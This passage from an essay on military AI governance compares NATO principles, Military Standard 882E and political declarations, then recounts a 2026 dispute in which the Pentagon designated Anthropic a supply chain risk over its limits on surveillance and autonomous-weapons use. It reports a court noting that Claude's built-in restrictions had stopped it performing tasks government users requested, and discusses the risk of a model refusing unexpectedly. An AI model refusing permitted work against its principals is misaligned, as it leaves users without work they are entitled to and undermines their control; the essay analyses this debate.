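NATO adopted its principles on AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the principle on responsibility as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". The first half closely follows an American principle of 2020. Britain uses most of the competing phrases. The same article reports that British rules require "appropriate human oversight", while a wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

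The directive requires weapons to meet Military Standard 882E, a general American standard for system safety. Under this standard, engineers list possible hazards, grade each by severity and probability, and try to remove or reduce it. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

| Standard | What someone could measure | Who checks | What follows from failure |
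|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Whether a state reviews and tests its systems | The state itself | Criticism at most |
| A Coruña text | Whether a state assesses risks and tests its systems | The state itself | Criticism at most |
| NATO principle | Whether a named person is responsible | Mainly members' own armed forces | No penalty in the principle itself |
| Military Standard 882E | Estimated severity and probability of each hazard | The programme's engineers and officials | Redesign, or an official accepts the risk |

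In the first three, the moral judgement is mostly implicit in general words such as "appropriate" and "responsible". Officers and parliaments can at least quote them when they ask a ministry for its test results. Governments that disagree about a treaty also supported the declaration, although moral argument had not united them.

Under the safety standard, an official who signs to accept a risk is making a moral judgement, since no calculation shows that a risk is acceptable. The severity scale also contains a moral judgement, because it puts any hazard that could cause a death in the worst category. A fault that might kill one shepherd therefore gets the same grade as one that might kill fifty. But the standard also requires an engineer who knows that a gun mistakes walking sticks for rifles to record the hazard, and a named official to fix it or accept it. Many philosophers have argued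 that somebody should bear responsibility for such risks, and this procedure assigns that responsibility before anyone is hurt.

### Suppliers' conditions

A company that sells AI can write its own standard of conduct into the contract. Such terms led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the department wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against them.

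Negotiations broke down, and Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its models from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Anthropic alleged in court that the government was illegally retaliating against it. The administration called the designation a national security measure. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

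A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks government users requested, and thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. In August, another federal judge had sided with Anthropic in a separate case about wider restrictions.

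The dispute was about who may rule out a use that the law permits. The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and their officers answer for the use of force, and that a commander must know whether the software will work. Anthropic's position fits the view that a legal use can still be unethical, and that a manufacturer shares responsibility for what it sells. The concern about reliability is strongest when a model refuses a task unexpectedly, perhaps while a missile is approaching. It is weaker when the limit is a condition both sides accepted before anyone depended on the software.

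Such a condition needs clear terms, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. If "fully autonomous" covers everything that selects and engages targets without further human input, a contract might bar the software's use even in a Phalanx gun. Somebody also has to decide which uses to exclude, and that moral judgement is at least made openly.

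The company can enforce its terms partly through contracts and partly by training the model to refuse prohibited requests, and it can withhold its product if the customer breaks the terms. These measures can limit a particular product within days, without the consent of 128 governments. But the customer can buy from another company, which may set no such conditions.

The White House has since tried to end this kind of leverage. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to prevent any company from blocking, disabling or degrading an AI system they depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum itself is a little narrower, since it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" such conduct and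 allows exceptions of up to a year.

The same clause forbids companies from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should help weapons reviewers, who need to know which version they are testing. It also leaves the department with more of the responsibility for limiting autonomous weapons, so those limits depend more on the directive it has been ordered to rewrite.
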